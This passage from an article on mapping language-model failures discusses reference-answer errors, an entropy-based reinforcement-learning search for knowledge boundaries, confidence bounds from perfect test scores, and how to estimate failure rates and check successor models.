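The program uses only questions with a definite answer. The model that writes them can search the web and run Python code to work out or check the reference answer. A separate step compares the tested model's answer with this reference. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 describes the error in each wrong answer, and a clustering program groups the failures by both question and error. A language model summarizes each group from a few typical failures and some at the edge of the group, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right.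 These pairs help show where the failures stop, so the summary is less likely to describe them too broadly.

Wrong reference answers can do more damage in a search than in an ordinary test, because the search generates more questions like those that produced recorded failures, including false ones. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and the tested model is wrong on 10% of questions, about a third of the recorded failures are false. Looking things up and running code should reduce such errors, but people still need to check a sample of the failures by hand.

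### Letting uncertainty guide the next question

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning to look for the boundary of a model's knowledge. Their boundary is simpler than the nested ones described earlier. It separates questions a model can answer confidently and accurately from those it can't. They tested three small, older models, two from the ChatGLM series and one from the Llama family.

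A stronger model writes the questions. After each answer, the program calculates the entropy of the target's token probabilities,

E = −Σ P(w) log P(w),

which is low when the model strongly favours one token w and high when it spreads its probability over many. An entropy below a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the question is within the model's knowledge. The reward for a question is the size of the change from the previous answer,

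r = |E_previous − E_current|.

The program learns from these rewards which questions tend to produce large changes, now or later in the conversation. It usually picks the question with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random so that it doesn't keep repeating the same questions. A round ends when the entropy falls below the threshold or the program runs out of steps.

Wang and Lu expect entropy to change sharply at the boundary of a model's knowledge. But a program could collect high rewards without asking questions near that boundary, by alternating between trivial and impossible ones. Moving from an entropy of 30 to 180 gives a reward of 150 points, and moving back gives another 150. Wang and Lu report that their questions do lie near the boundary, but rewarding the program for finding two similar questions with very different entropies would target it more directly.

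The search also never checks whether an answer is right, so it would count a confident mistake, such as Gemma's answer to the question about the Volvo bus, as knowledge. On three sets of questions written by people, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with only 67% to 70% accuracy, averaged over the two types, though this was better than the other methods compared.

Wang and Lu used entropy thresholds such as 40 and 170, but the entropy of a single token is only about 17 bits even when a model gives 100,000 tokens equal probability. The program presumably adds up the entropy over the whole answer, so a long answer could count as uncertain just because it is long. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove this effect.

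### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester draws 300 questions at random and the model answers all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that answers a million questions a day could still fail on nearly 10,000 of them. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a failure.

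The limit for any single category of question is much weaker. If the 300 questions consist of 12 from each of 25 categories, a perfect score in one category still allows a failure rate as high as about 22% there. The test can also easily miss a rare weakness, since if one question in 10,000 triggers a failure, 300 random questions have only a 3% chance of including one.

These calculations also apply only to the population the tester sampled. A perfect score on school exam questions doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate for questions from hospital staff. Adding more benchmarks doesn't guarantee better coverage either, because they may all leave out the same kinds of task. In ADeLe, for example, most benchmarks require neither spatial reasoning nor an understanding of other minds.

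### From failures found to failure rates

Adaptive search is better at finding rare failures because it concentrates on questions where they seem likely. For the same reason, the share of its questions that a model fails is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. When Huang and colleagues started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 38% of the questions in its search and Llama 3.1 8B failed 86%. Even the comparison between the two models is uncertain, because each search produced its own questions.

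To estimate how common a failure is, a researcher has to follow the search with a random sample of users' questions. Suppose a search suggests that a model often gets time zones wrong. The researcher could write new time-zone questions and find that the model fails 60% of them, then find that 0.5% of the questions in the random sample involve time zones. If the new questions resemble the ones users ask, this weakness affects about 0.3% of all users' questions.

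The 60% must come from new questions, because the search selected the topic partly for its bad results. If a program tests a model with three questions on each of 200 topics, and the model fails 20% of questions on every topic, it will on average fail all three questions on one or two topics by chance. Those topics would look like the model's worst weaknesses even though all 200 are equally hard.

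### When a new model replaces the old one

A map of one model's failures may not describe its successor. Counting capacity fell sharply after Claude Opus 4.6, so a map of that model would have missed a new weakness in the next version. A map can also list weaknesses that later models no longer have, which would happen if someone applied GPT-5's low-effort garden-path score to them. Saban does not claim that clusters built from small models would carry over to much stronger ones.

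Testing the successor on the old failures takes little effort, but a good result is ambiguous because developers may have trained the model on those questions once they were public. A tester therefore also needs to try new questions of the same kinds and search for weaknesses that the older model didn't have. If the successor passes the published questions but fails new ones that are just as hard, it has probably learned the published answers but still has the weakness.
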